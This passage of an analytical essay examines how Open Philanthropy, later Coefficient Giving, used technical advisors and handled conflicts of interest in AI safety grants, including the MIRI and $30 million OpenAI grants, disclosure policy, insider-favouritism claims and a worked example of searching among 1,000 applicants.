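Open Philanthropy said the early increase was largely due to a very positive review of logical induction. The unnamed reviewer was a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. At least one of the funder's close advisors also rated this person as outstanding. Staff had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

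The advisor's role was to vouch for the reviewer. Open Philanthropy did not report that any advisor had recommended the grant, or explain who had suggested the reviewer. Its advisors' combined opinions still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it became more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Under hits-based giving, such a chance is worth funding.

The made-up numbers above help explain why one review could matter so much. If most reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not the work was good, an enthusiastic review is much stronger evidence than another sceptical one. But a funder who keeps asking more reviewers will eventually find an enthusiastic one. If ten researchers independently read work of no real value, and each had a 5% chance of liking it, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did. Open Philanthropy didn't publish how many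 people it had asked.

Open Philanthropy also gave a reason unrelated to the quality of the research. In 2016 it had made few AI grants, so a large one to MIRI might have looked like a strong endorsement. By late 2017 it had made several others. It said it would not generally give a lab so much because of one good review, and that the case for the grant also rested on MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive views and history in the field.

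### Setting grant sizes by committee

For its next grants to MIRI, Open Philanthropy used a different kind of outside advice. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and "trusted outside advisors" who knew the organisations concerned. The group set the size of grants to several of the largest grantees in the effective altruism community. The description does not name the members.

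Committee members read material from each organisation, met to discuss it, and then each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget. They could also vote to save part of it. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. Suppose five members proposed $0, $0, $1 million, $1 million and $8 million for one group. The average is $2 million, although four members wanted to give $1 million or less. A majority vote would not have reflected how keen the fifth member was. Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for this kind of individual judgement, which suits a funder looking for a few big successes.

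Staff set up the committee because they were struggling to decide how much to give each group. They also admitted they didn't understand the grantees well enough to provide the oversight they wanted, given how much of the groups' money came from Open Philanthropy. Other donors sometimes assumed Open Philanthropy had investigated the groups more thoroughly than it had.

In February 2019, the committee set the amount of a two-year grant to MIRI, which came to $2,652,500 after a later addition, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). The committee chose $7,703,750 for MIRI in 2020, according to Open Philanthropy. It also set a $1,593,333 grant to Ought, a group working on ways to break hard reasoning tasks into smaller steps, which Open Philanthropy considered relevant to AI alignment.

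For both MIRI grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and it did not describe a new technical review for either. MIRI's funding therefore grew to many times the 2016 amount without a published explanation of why its research now deserved so much more. The committee may have had good reasons, but outsiders can check them far less easily than the reasons for the original $500,000.

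Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two grantmaking teams.

### Advisors and the 2025 open call

The field has changed a lot since four researchers could advise on most of it. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, in 2021 Amodei co-founded the AI company Anthropic and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. A good advisor in a small field may later run or work for an organisation that wants a grant, which can create a conflict of interest.

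Open Philanthropy was still using technical advisors in 2025, but earlier in the process. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025), an open call for technical AI safety research, offered roughly $40 million and listed 21 research areas. Staff drew up the list "in consultation with our technical advisors". They preferred applications in those areas but expected to fund some outside them.

Advice at this point can affect far more people than a review of one organisation or paper, because an advisor who leaves a subject off the list may discourage everyone who works on it from applying. Open Philanthropy warned that the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew and was not meant to be an objective ranking of what mattered most.

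It also told applicants which areas it favoured, including tests of whether AI systems could escape human control. It set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. A group with ideas as unusual as MIRI's were in 2016 might well have had to apply in one of those categories. The high bar may be sensible, since such proposals are hard to judge, but the advisors in 2016 were also least sure of their judgment on this kind of work.

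The 2025 call did not name the advisors, so applicants couldn't tell from it whose advice had shaped the funder's list of preferred subjects, or whether any of those advisors worked on those subjects themselves. In 2016, by contrast, MIRI knew who would be judging its research and could publish a reply to their arguments.

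## Handling conflicts of interest among advisors, staff and grantees

In a small field, the people who know enough to judge a project have often worked, studied or lived with the people running it. In 2015 Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to an open call for AI safety research run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) ends with a long list of ties between staff and the people involved:

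- Daniel Dewey, who helped run the call, was a friend and former coworker of Nick Beckstead, who took part in decisions about the grant.
- One applicant was a friend of several staff and a paid scientific advisor to Open Philanthropy.
- Five applicants had links to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where Beckstead had worked and was still an associate.
- Two proposals came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee.
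- Two came from MIRI. Its former executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, now worked for GiveWell, and its current one, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, Helen Toner and Ben Hoffman.

An expert panel made the final choices, but Open Philanthropy's staff attended its last meeting and focused on the borderline proposals, which would be funded only with Open Philanthropy's money. If one of those proposals came from a staff member's friend, the friendship could have affected the size of the grant.

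Disclosure is the mildest safeguard. The person with the conflict tells whoever makes the decision, or tells the public. This takes little effort and lets the funder keep using that person's knowledge, but it works only if the people told know how much to discount that person's opinion. A second reviewer with no stake can check the opinion directly, though a small field may have nobody suitable. Recusal takes the person out of the decision, so the funder loses what they know. Even then, colleagues may be reluctant to vote against a friend's partner.

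The strictest option is to ban grants wherever there is a close tie. One critic of Open Philanthropy proposed this for organisations where a staff member's partner works, then withdrew the idea when others pointed out how many people it would cover. A funder with dozens of staff may support organisations that employ thousands. A participant in the same discussion checked the rules at Carnegie and the Gates Foundation and found that both require disclosure but neither bans such grants.

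Open Philanthropy chose to disclose conflicts of interest to its own decision-makers. In its essay on hits-based giving, which defended relying on friends, it rejected recusal as a general rule and listed other precautions. It would look for the best counterarguments, ask staff without ties for their views, and try to have key staff understand the main issues themselves. Staff would also consider how their relationships might be distorting their judgement. Most of these precautions depend on people noticing their own bias.

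### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

A much harder case for the precautions arose in March 2017. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was then a nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing AI. It approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support. Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other board member, oversee its safety and governance work.

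Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended on its partnership with OpenAI. It expected the money to do some good by itself, but mainly wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that the most important organisations would be a few outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, one of these organisations could have far more influence than a group that worked only on reducing risk. A close partnership would also help staff respond to situations they couldn't predict.

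Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted this description, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It thought another AI company, Vicarious, might fit too, but Vicarious published too little for staff to be confident.

The grant page disclosed that two of those advisors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. The funder's view that OpenAI was a leading lab therefore rested partly on advice from a group that included two OpenAI employees. Both also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, the executive director who would join OpenAI's board, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

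Open Philanthropy also counted some of these ties in the grant's favour. It wrote that "informal relationships" between the two organisations, and their shared location in San Francisco, would help them communicate. That is plausible, but a funder that counts friendships in a grant's favour has to be especially careful not to overrate the grantee because of them.

Staff also visited OpenAI, talked with its leaders, and discussed the grant with other AI labs and safety organisations. They acknowledged an earlier disagreement with OpenAI. When it launched, OpenAI had emphasised distributing AI as broadly as possible, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous if some breakthroughs needed to stay secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer saw any clear disagreement, and it described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us".

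### What critics and defenders said about the grant

Ben Hoffman, one of the analysts in the 2015 disclosures, published an early criticism of the OpenAI grant, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). The $30 million grant was only 3% of the roughly $1 billion that OpenAI was expected to have. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted something else, and thought this was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Donors who relied on Open Philanthropy to identify good AI safety work might take the grant, which was 60 times the size of MIRI's 2016 grant, as a sign that OpenAI was safe to support.

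Some readers replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed Open Philanthropy's approval. Others pointed out that the $1 billion had only been pledged, and most of it might not have arrived. Hoffman answered that if the money did matter, that was worse, because Open Philanthropy was then helping to expand a lab that Hoffman believed was increasing the danger.

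The money probably mattered to OpenAI. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of around $32 million. The grant, $10 million a year, would have covered nearly a third of that. This weakens Hoffman's argument that the payment was nominal and strengthens the objection that the grant helped OpenAI go faster.

Karnofsky later defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal, but said this wasn't the only consideration. The board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage, and he thought OpenAI had done a number of good things and set some important precedents. Other defenders add that OpenAI would almost certainly have survived without the grant, perhaps by looking for investors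 a little sooner.

Many of these arguments are about whether the grant turned out well. That is a separate question from whether Open Philanthropy made the decision properly, because a biased process can reach a good decision by luck, and a careful process doesn't guarantee one.

The process had a clear weakness. Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties but did not name the grant investigator or say whether Karnofsky, Amodei or Christiano had stepped back from any part of the decision. If the investigator worked under Karnofsky, they were assessing a plan to put their boss on the board of his future brother-in-law's employer, and even a scrupulous person would find it hard to recommend against that. A reviewer from outside Open Philanthropy would have been a better check than any colleague, and the $30 million grant was easily large enough to justify finding one.

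Other AI researchers could check the advisors' judgement about which labs were leading, and that judgement proved right about OpenAI. The view that OpenAI's leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values was more vulnerable to bias, because people tend to think well of organisations where their friends work, and other labs couldn't easily correct that view.

The grant's results are harder to judge. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years to assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. Defenders say that Karnofsky pressed the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that confidentiality prevents them from giving details. Outsiders therefore have little way to test the main argument for the grant.

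Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded the rival company Anthropic. Toner, who had also worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that September. She was still a member in November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman (Fan and Nguyen). Olson (2026) writes in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the board acted over complaints that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Altman returned after a staff revolt, and the board now has a new set of members.

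Critics take this as evidence that the seat brought little lasting influence. Defenders reply that Altman's removal looked for a few days as though it might last, so it wasn't foolish in 2017 to expect a board seat to matter. Both can be right, because the board had the formal power to remove the chief executive but couldn't enforce its decision when the company's staff opposed it.

### The end of public disclosure

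In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that Open Philanthropy's thinking had changed about which information was important to share, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. The policy does not mention the reaction to the OpenAI grant.

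Open Philanthropy also removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few where people had already discussed the ties in public, or where the ties were important for understanding a grant. It kept the OpenAI disclosure but removed the one for the Future of Life Institute, so its page on that grant now goes straight from the plans for follow-up to the sources. The full list is still available only because GiveWell kept its older copy online.

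The privacy argument has some force. The 2015 list showed who shared a house with whom, and one applicant's only stated tie was being a long-time GiveWell donor and fan. Few readers could have used that to judge the grant. But the list also showed that Beckstead was a trustee of one applicant, a formal and plainly relevant position. Open Philanthropy could have stopped publishing friendships and living arrangements while still publishing jobs, board seats and marriages.

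GiveWell has kept publishing such ties. GiveWell (2022) explains that its UK arm discloses highly important relationships prominently and, for transparency, lists relatively unimportant ones on a separate page. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* also reports that Daniela Amodei, who sits on GiveWell's board, recuses herself from its decisions about two people who help choose some of Anthropic's directors, and about the organisations they lead.

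Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, returned in September 2026 as a member of its boards, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation similarly said in a note attached to its announcement that he would recuse himself in connection with his role as a senior technical advisor, which Axios places at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

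Open Philanthropy still required investigators to disclose relevant relationships internally before anyone approved a grant. Approvers could then take those relationships into account, but rejected applicants and rival organisations could not see whether they had.

### When an investigator has to step aside

Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure policy told investigators to report their ties and left any further action to the people approving the grant. Some critics have said that Open Philanthropy requires disclosure but not recusal. That was a fair reading of the 2017 policy, but it does not accurately describe the fuller conflict-of-interest policy, which Open Philanthropy had summarised publicly by 2025.

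That policy defines a conflict of interest as an actual or perceived conflict between someone's private interests and their work for the funder. In the 2025 summary, Open Philanthropy separated continuing conflicts from one-off ones, such as a grantee paying for a staff member to attend an event. Its examples of continuing conflicts included a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, and one who investigates a grant to a friend or supervises the person investigating it. The last example would cover an executive director in Karnofsky's position.

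Grant investigators face an extra layer of review. Each one keeps a list of personal, professional and financial ties that might overlap with their grants, and must update it at least once a year. The list covers family members, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, people they have mentored and anyone who supports them financially. The legal team reads the list, consults senior staff and decides what to do about each serious conflict. The investigator may have to tell the other people approving the grant, accept an independent reviewer or leave the investigation.

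The funder can require recusal, but no relationship, including marriage, triggers it automatically. The legal team considers how strong the conflict is, how likely bias or the appearance of unfairness is, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The last factor makes sense, but it makes an investigator more likely to stay on a grant in a specialised area, where few other people can judge the work and ties are likely to be closest.

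Coefficient Giving's undated *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a newer version issued since the name change, keeps the three possible responses and most of the wording but drops the examples of one-off and continuing conflicts. The legal team now "recommends" measures, whereas it used to prepare a "material conflicts" list that required the investigator to take certain steps. This may only be a change of wording, since the newer version still mentions required steps and requiring recusal.

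The more substantial change is a new section on nonprofit boards. Staff who join a board owe that nonprofit loyalty and confidentiality, which can conflict with their duties to the funder. Coefficient Giving so generally discourages its staff from joining boards, especially those of grantees or possible grantees, and suggests they attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead. It still allows board service under certain conditions. An arrangement like the one with OpenAI would now need an exception to that general advice.

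The policy applies to "team members", but it is unclear from the published summary whether that includes outside technical advisors. This is a serious gap, because Amodei and Christiano were advisors, not grant investigators. Advisors may have to follow separate internal rules, but applicants have no way of knowing. The list of relationships also does not obviously cover an advisor's attachment to their own line of research, which was one of the difficulties in the 2016 review of MIRI.

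The funder also does not publish how often it has required an independent reviewer or a recusal. A yearly count without names would show whether the legal team uses these powers and would still respect the privacy that Open Philanthropy wanted to protect in 2017. Anyone who suspects a breach can, according to Coefficient Giving's *Contact Us*, report it anonymously through EthicsPoint, an outside organisation that reviews complaints before passing them on, but people can report only ties they know about.

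### Ties to future donors

Karnofsky has left the funder and now works at Anthropic, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes in describing the company's many links to effective altruism. Recusal could address a grant investigator's friendship with him, but it would do much less about a conflict that affects the funder as a whole.

In September 2026 Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and one of the two main vehicles expected to handle a wave of donations from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic's founders and staff give through Coefficient Giving, it will use their money to support groups that test, criticise or seek to regulate their company. The technology news site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies would then depend on how much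 those companies are worth.

Money from donors whose fortunes come from Anthropic can cause trouble even without conditions attached. An investigator might hesitate over a grant to a harsh critic of the company because an important donor could dislike it, and no list of personal relationships would reveal this. Staff already may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, but that rule covers their own investments, not their employer's income. Good Ventures could help by continuing to pay for work on Anthropic with its own money, so that those grants don't rely on those donors.

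## Checking whether personal networks favour insiders

Critics who say that Open Philanthropy favours insiders make several claims. Some say that people with close ties to the staff are more likely to get grants. Others say that applicants have to live in the San Francisco Bay Area, that staff overlook unfamiliar kinds of research, or that the grantmakers come from too few career backgrounds. These claims need different evidence, and some are better supported than others.

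### Ties to staff

In 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum started a *Criticism Thread* about Open Philanthropy. The opening post named four groups that had received substantial funding for technical alignment research in the previous two years: the Alignment Research Center, CHAI, MATS and Redwood Research. The contributor wrote that a leader of each group except CHAI was or had been in a relationship with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and that the funder's main technical grantmakers worked out of Redwood's office. The contributor concluded that close ties to staff seemed "almost necessary" for getting funded.

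Someone replied with a list of Open Philanthropy's large technical AI safety grants in 2021 and 2022:

| Grantee | Total |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research (two grants) | $20.1 million |
| Professors at many universities | $14.4 million |
| CHAI | $11.3 million |
| Aleksander Madry, MIT | $1.4 million |
| Hofvarpnir Studios | $1.4 million |
| BERI, for its work with CHAI | $1.1 million |
| BERI, for MATS | $1.0 million |

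The grants on the list total $50.7 million. Redwood and MATS received about 42% of that, and the rest went to grantees for which the post had alleged no relationship. The Alignment Research Center received only $265,000, too little to make the list, although the post said its chief executive was married to a grantmaker. So a relationship was not "almost necessary". But 42% is a large share, and nearly all of it went to Redwood, so it is hard to infer a general tendency. Redwood may have been an exceptionally good grantee, an exceptionally well-connected one, or both.

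Sharing an office may matter as much as the relationships that investigators have to list, and that list may not include a person at the next desk. An investigator who eats lunch with a research team can hear about its new results months before outsiders do, and the team can get the investigator's attention without waiting for an email reply.

Another commenter objected that the pattern did not show that knowing staff helps people get grants. Working on alignment leads people to meet others in the field, including grantmakers, and to seek money from a funder of alignment research. Funded people would then know the staff even if knowing them made no difference to funding decisions.

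That explains why grantees know the staff better than the general public does, but not any difference between two alignment researchers when only one knows a grantmaker. Such a difference could also have innocent explanations. Better researchers may be easier to meet, and grants themselves create ties, because an investigator spends weeks talking to a grantee and then keeps checking in. For example, a friendship that a critic noticed in 2023 may have started with a grant in 2021.

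There is some testimony that personal ties affect how applications are judged. One researcher, who had turned down a part-time grantmaking job, wrote that grantmakers had sometimes asked for the researcher's opinion of applicants, and that this obviously helps friends of friends. A grantmaker could answer that this is just checking references. Both descriptions can be accurate, and in either case the practice disadvantages applicants whom neither the grantmakers nor the people they consult have met.

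### Living in the Bay Area

Living in the Bay Area was clearly not a requirement for funding, although the 2023 post called it "a must". Madry works at MIT, on the US east coast, one of the places the post had described as neglected. Most of the money did go to the Bay Area, however. Redwood, CHAI and the two BERI grants account for $33.5 million of the list, or about two-thirds, and some of the professors presumably work there as well.

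A commenter who had spent time in Berkeley gave a different explanation. People who care about AI safety move there because everyone else in the field is there and they expect to get more done near them. Those who have been around longest tend to run research organisations or make grants at Open Philanthropy. They share offices, friends and parties, and some end up dating. On this account, able people move to Berkeley and then meet the grantmakers, so they are already concentrated there before anyone applies for money.

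This is probably right about how the ties arise, but people can still be left out for reasons that have little to do with research ability. Moving to one of the most expensive parts of the United States takes savings, a visa and few family obligations. Open Philanthropy was also partly responsible for the concentration of talent in Berkeley. If its grants pay for the offices and salaries that make Berkeley worth moving to, it can't treat that concentration as a given.

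One of the thread's two suggestions was that Open Philanthropy consider leaving the Bay Area, or at least publish an analysis of whether moving would reduce bias more than it reduced grantmakers' knowledge. The other was regranting, in which a funder gives many outside people their own budgets to make grants without central approval. The commenter from Berkeley suspected that the regrantors would by default be people who already received grants. A funder could avoid that by choosing regrantors in other cities, though it would first have to find them.

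### Unfamiliar research and limited staff time

In *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* (2025), an adviser to AI safety projects who had skimmed about five years of Open Philanthropy's grants complained that it spent heavily on academics, interpretability and tests of AI models. The reviewer thought most of this work could never scale to superintelligence. The reviewer also thought staff relied too much on "legible signals of worthiness" such as credentials, and too seldom backed strange work on its technical merits. But the review praised some grants for building the field and helping people change careers. The same person probably also wrote the comment on Mendel's recruitment post about three calls with grantmakers, so the two complaints are not independent.

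Relying on credentials is almost the opposite of favouring friends, since a stranger can show anybody a good publication record. Both complaints could still be true, because a funder short of time might trust both people it knows and people whose record is easy to check. Researchers who are both unknown and uncredentialed would then lose out. Many people doing conceptual work on alignment fit that description, since much of this work is done outside universities.

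Staff partly agree that they miss opportunities. A colleague of Mendel's, commenting on *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), thought the team was probably neglecting other research areas as large as interpretability and theory, and that each would need a new grantmaker. Hazell, who worked on the AI governance team for two and a half years, describes much the same problem there in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). He writes that even a week spent on an area nobody had properly examined could turn up exciting opportunities.

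Open Philanthropy's main explanation was a shortage of staff. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants, said shortly before the 2025 open call that limited capacity had restricted the team's grantmaking for the previous year or two, partly because it struggled to hire technical grantmakers. Favaloro also said that when staff looked for what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

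Open Philanthropy was indeed short of staff for technical research grants. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who had studied MIRI's work, left before May 2021. Ajeya Cotra, for a time the only person who worked mainly on these grants, began making them in November 2022. Most of the large grants debated in the 2023 thread therefore date from a period when few people, if any, did this job full time.

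A staff shortage may well lead investigators to favour insiders, since busy people rely on those they already know. Hiring more staff would help if the cause is a lack of time, but it would do little about a preference for friends.

Favaloro's other point, that there was little to miss, would answer the critics better if he had explained how staff looked for projects. If they asked their usual contacts, they would have heard about the projects those contacts knew. "Ready to fund" is also a demanding standard, which the project that became Theorem would not have met when Gross first wrote to Mendel.

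Hazell was less reassuring than Favaloro. He regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. The two accounts concern different teams and standards, so both may be accurate. Hazell was trying to persuade people to become grantmakers, so he had reason to stress what more staff could do.

### What Good Ventures would not fund

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, thinks the narrowing came from the donor, Dustin Moskovitz, rather than from the grantmakers. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (April 2025), he argued that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He said that after this, a project had to be both good and obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation. According to Habryka, staff had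 too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so projects that needed explaining went unfunded.

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and would not enter new ones by default. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, was among the groups that lost Good Ventures' support, which gives him a personal stake. His case also does not fit easily with the simplest version of the charge that insiders are favoured. He had known Open Philanthropy's staff for years and had long, intense conversations with them about how they chose grants, but this did not protect Lightcone once the donor had decided to stop.

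Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. Moskovitz had already objected to calling the change a matter of public relations. He said that energy, attention and political influence were also limited, and ran out sooner than money.

Muehlhauser, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, had answered some similar complaints in November 2024. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that people can't tell from a rejection why a grant was declined, and that most of the guesses he had heard about his colleagues' reasons were wrong. He said they often thought the work was good but a better fit for another donor, and that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures. He also said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI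 posed a catastrophic risk.

Habryka pressed Muehlhauser on right-of-centre AI policy groups. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some of this advocacy, though he said the restriction was vaguer and narrower than critics claimed. His team recommended such groups to other donors instead. He said that after years of searching, the shortage was of promising projects, not money. Habryka replied that Muehlhauser never met most of the people who could do this work well, partly because of Open Philanthropy's earlier choices.

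Favaloro and Muehlhauser both inferred from their searches that few good projects existed, but critics doubt that they searched in the right places. Muehlhauser's evidence is a little better because his team also had an open call that any conservative group could have answered, though a group that believed the funder disliked conservatives might not have applied.

Habryka also estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so that Open Philanthropy usually could not get a grant funded if Good Ventures refused it. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team. By Berger's figures, other donors gave about a fifth of the total across all causes in 2025, so a refusal by Good Ventures may now matter less. Berger later said that Good Ventures had become open to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, and to work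 on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern.

### The grantmakers' own careers

In mid-2025, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress for AI regulation, reviewed the public career histories of grantmakers at five AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy. The director wanted to know why funders seemed to prefer research to political advocacy, and suspected it was because most grantmakers had been researchers.

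Few of the people counted had much political experience. One had clear advocacy experience, five were borderline cases and ten had a little. The director treated each borderline case as half an advocacy expert and each person with a little experience as 15% of one, for a total of five experts. A similar calculation gave 19 researchers, or almost four for each advocate. The ratio depends on these weights, and some of the borderline cases seem to have been jobs that one funder was still advertising. If only the clear cases count, the ratio is 15 to 1.

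It is harder to show that this affected the grants. The director estimated that the funders made about three research grants for each advocacy grant, which is close to the ratio among the staff. But the director also estimated that the field of US AI governance had three researchers for each advocate, so a neutral funder that drew its staff and grantees from that field would have similar ratios. Funders' earlier grants partly shaped the field's ratio, though, which weakens this objection.

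The director also had a stake in the answer, because Open Philanthropy had recently decided not to fund the Center for AI Policy. All five funders saw the criticism before publication, and several corrected errors in it, but none gave an explanation that satisfied the director.

There are some answers to the substance of this criticism. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and most of the funders at least occasionally consult outsiders with political experience. The director thought that many of these outsiders were too junior and that grantmakers could ignore them without consequence. In his 2024 post, Muehlhauser gave a different reason for favouring research. He wrote that staff were very unsure how large the risks from AI were and what would reduce them, so they mostly funded training and work to build basic knowledge. This reasoning is coherent, but people trained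 as researchers are also the most likely to find it convincing.

The funder's hiring also affects whether its networks favour insiders. Muehlhauser wrote that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, and named four colleagues he had hired that way, all of whom directed large sums within 18 months. Recent graduates haven't spent decades absorbing one profession's habits, but they also haven't worked in politics. Mendel wrote that being well networked in technical AI safety helps in his job. That makes sense for a job that consists largely of talking to researchers, but it means the same network influences who becomes a grantmaker and who gets a grant.

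The director also found that nobody at the five funders appeared to have made grants outside effective altruism. Many ordinary foundations score applications against written criteria, with a set number of points for each. The director had run such a system for homelessness services, where a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised. An evaluator could still favour a friend, but only by writing down a false score. Early AI safety research has few outcomes as easy to count as flats, and hits-based giving deliberately avoids fixed criteria. Scoring would also not help people who never apply.

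### What a list of grantees leaves out

Most arguments about insiders start from a list of people who got grants, which can mislead even when it is accurate. Suppose 100 people who know the staff apply and 20 get grants, while 10 strangers apply and 2 get grants. The list would show 20 insiders and 2 outsiders, although both groups had a 20% success rate. A critic would need to know who was rejected to compare those rates.

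The rejections would not be enough either. If insiders succeeded twice as often, they might be getting favours or they might have better projects, and we would need a measure of quality to tell which. Citations are a poor measure for AI safety, where the aim is to prevent something that may happen only once. Hits-based giving makes the two explanations even harder to separate, because favouritism looks overconfident and under-investigated from outside, and Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2016 essay that some of the best philanthropy is likely to look that way.

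People who never apply don't appear in a funder's records. The economist Danielle Li told the American Economic Association that a student at a rural institution who looks at a "clubby" field might decide not to enter it. A funder could discourage people in this way even if it treated every application fairly.

Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, had much better data on a different funder, the US National Institutes of Health, which relies on scientists to review grant applications. Li set out a way to separate what reviewers know from whom or what they favour. Reviewers who know more about work close to their own should be better at telling strong applications in that area from weak ones, whereas reviewers biased towards it should raise the scores of both.

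The published version of *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders could have made the choices worse. This is the best evidence for relying on people close to the work, but Li studied closeness of subject in an established science with formal review panels. An investigator who shares a house with an applicant has a personal tie, which is a different kind of closeness.

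*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded review in which reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. Experts may see more flaws in familiar work, and any favouritism may come from knowing who wrote the proposal.

Coefficient Giving already holds some of the records it would need for a similar study of itself. It could record, before each decision, whether anyone involved knew the applicant, then follow both funded and rejected projects for several years. It could remove the names from a sample of old proposals and have outside reviewers score them again. It could also check whether a researcher's chances changed when a grantmaker they knew joined or left, since that wouldn't affect the quality of the research. To learn about people who never applied, it would have to ask researchers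 who publish on relevant subjects whether they had considered applying. A simpler step, proposed in the 2023 post, would be to publish the share of money in each area that goes to organisations whose leaders have had intimate relationships with grantmakers.

### An example with 1,000 possible applicants

Even without favouritism, a funder has to choose between searching among people it knows and searching more widely. The invented numbers below show what the choice depends on.

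Suppose 1,000 people could apply and 100 of them have good projects. Staff know 100 of the 1,000, and 10 of those have good projects, the same proportion as among strangers. Staff judge people they know quite accurately, approving 9 of the 10 good projects and 3 of the 90 others. Of these 12 approvals, 75% are good.

Staff judge strangers less well. Of the 90 good projects among the 900 strangers, they approve 45. They also mistakenly approve 135 of the other 810. That makes 180 approvals, of which only 25% are good. The number of good projects funded then depends on how many grants the budget allows:

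| Grants available | Only people staff know | All approved projects, in random order | People staff know first, then strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | about 3 | 9 |
| 60 | 9 | about 17 | 21 |
| 192 | 9 | 54 | 54 |

With money for 12 grants, opening the competition to everyone and ignoring what staff know about people would lose two-thirds of the good projects that the narrow search finds. But the narrow search yields only 12 approved projects, even if there is money for 60. Giving the other 48 grants to people staff don't know would add 12 good projects and 36 failures.

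That is worthwhile only if a good project is worth at least the cost of four grants, because a 25% success rate among strangers means making about four grants for each good project. That rate is excellent by the standards of hits-based giving. Reading all 900 applications at two hours each would also take 1,800 hours of staff time, or about one person's working year, before any full investigations.

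One defence of personal networks is that able people move to Berkeley. If staff already know most of the best people, a wide search adds little. Suppose we change one of these assumptions, so that the 100 people staff know have 40 of the 100 good projects instead of 10. At the same error rates, staff would approve 36 good projects and 2 others from people they know. With money for 60 grants, they would give the remaining 22 to strangers, which would yield only about 4 more good projects.

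Favouritism instead raises the share of weaker projects that staff approve. If staff were so generous to the original 100 acquaintances that they mistakenly approved 21 of the 90 weaker projects instead of 3, only 30% of the approved projects would be good, barely better than the 25% for strangers.

Outsiders can observe only the budget in this example. Technical AI safety giving more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. Unless the staff's number of good contacts grew as quickly, a search that made sense for the 2024 budget would miss more good projects with the 2025 budget.

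## Early open calls, from 2015 to 2023

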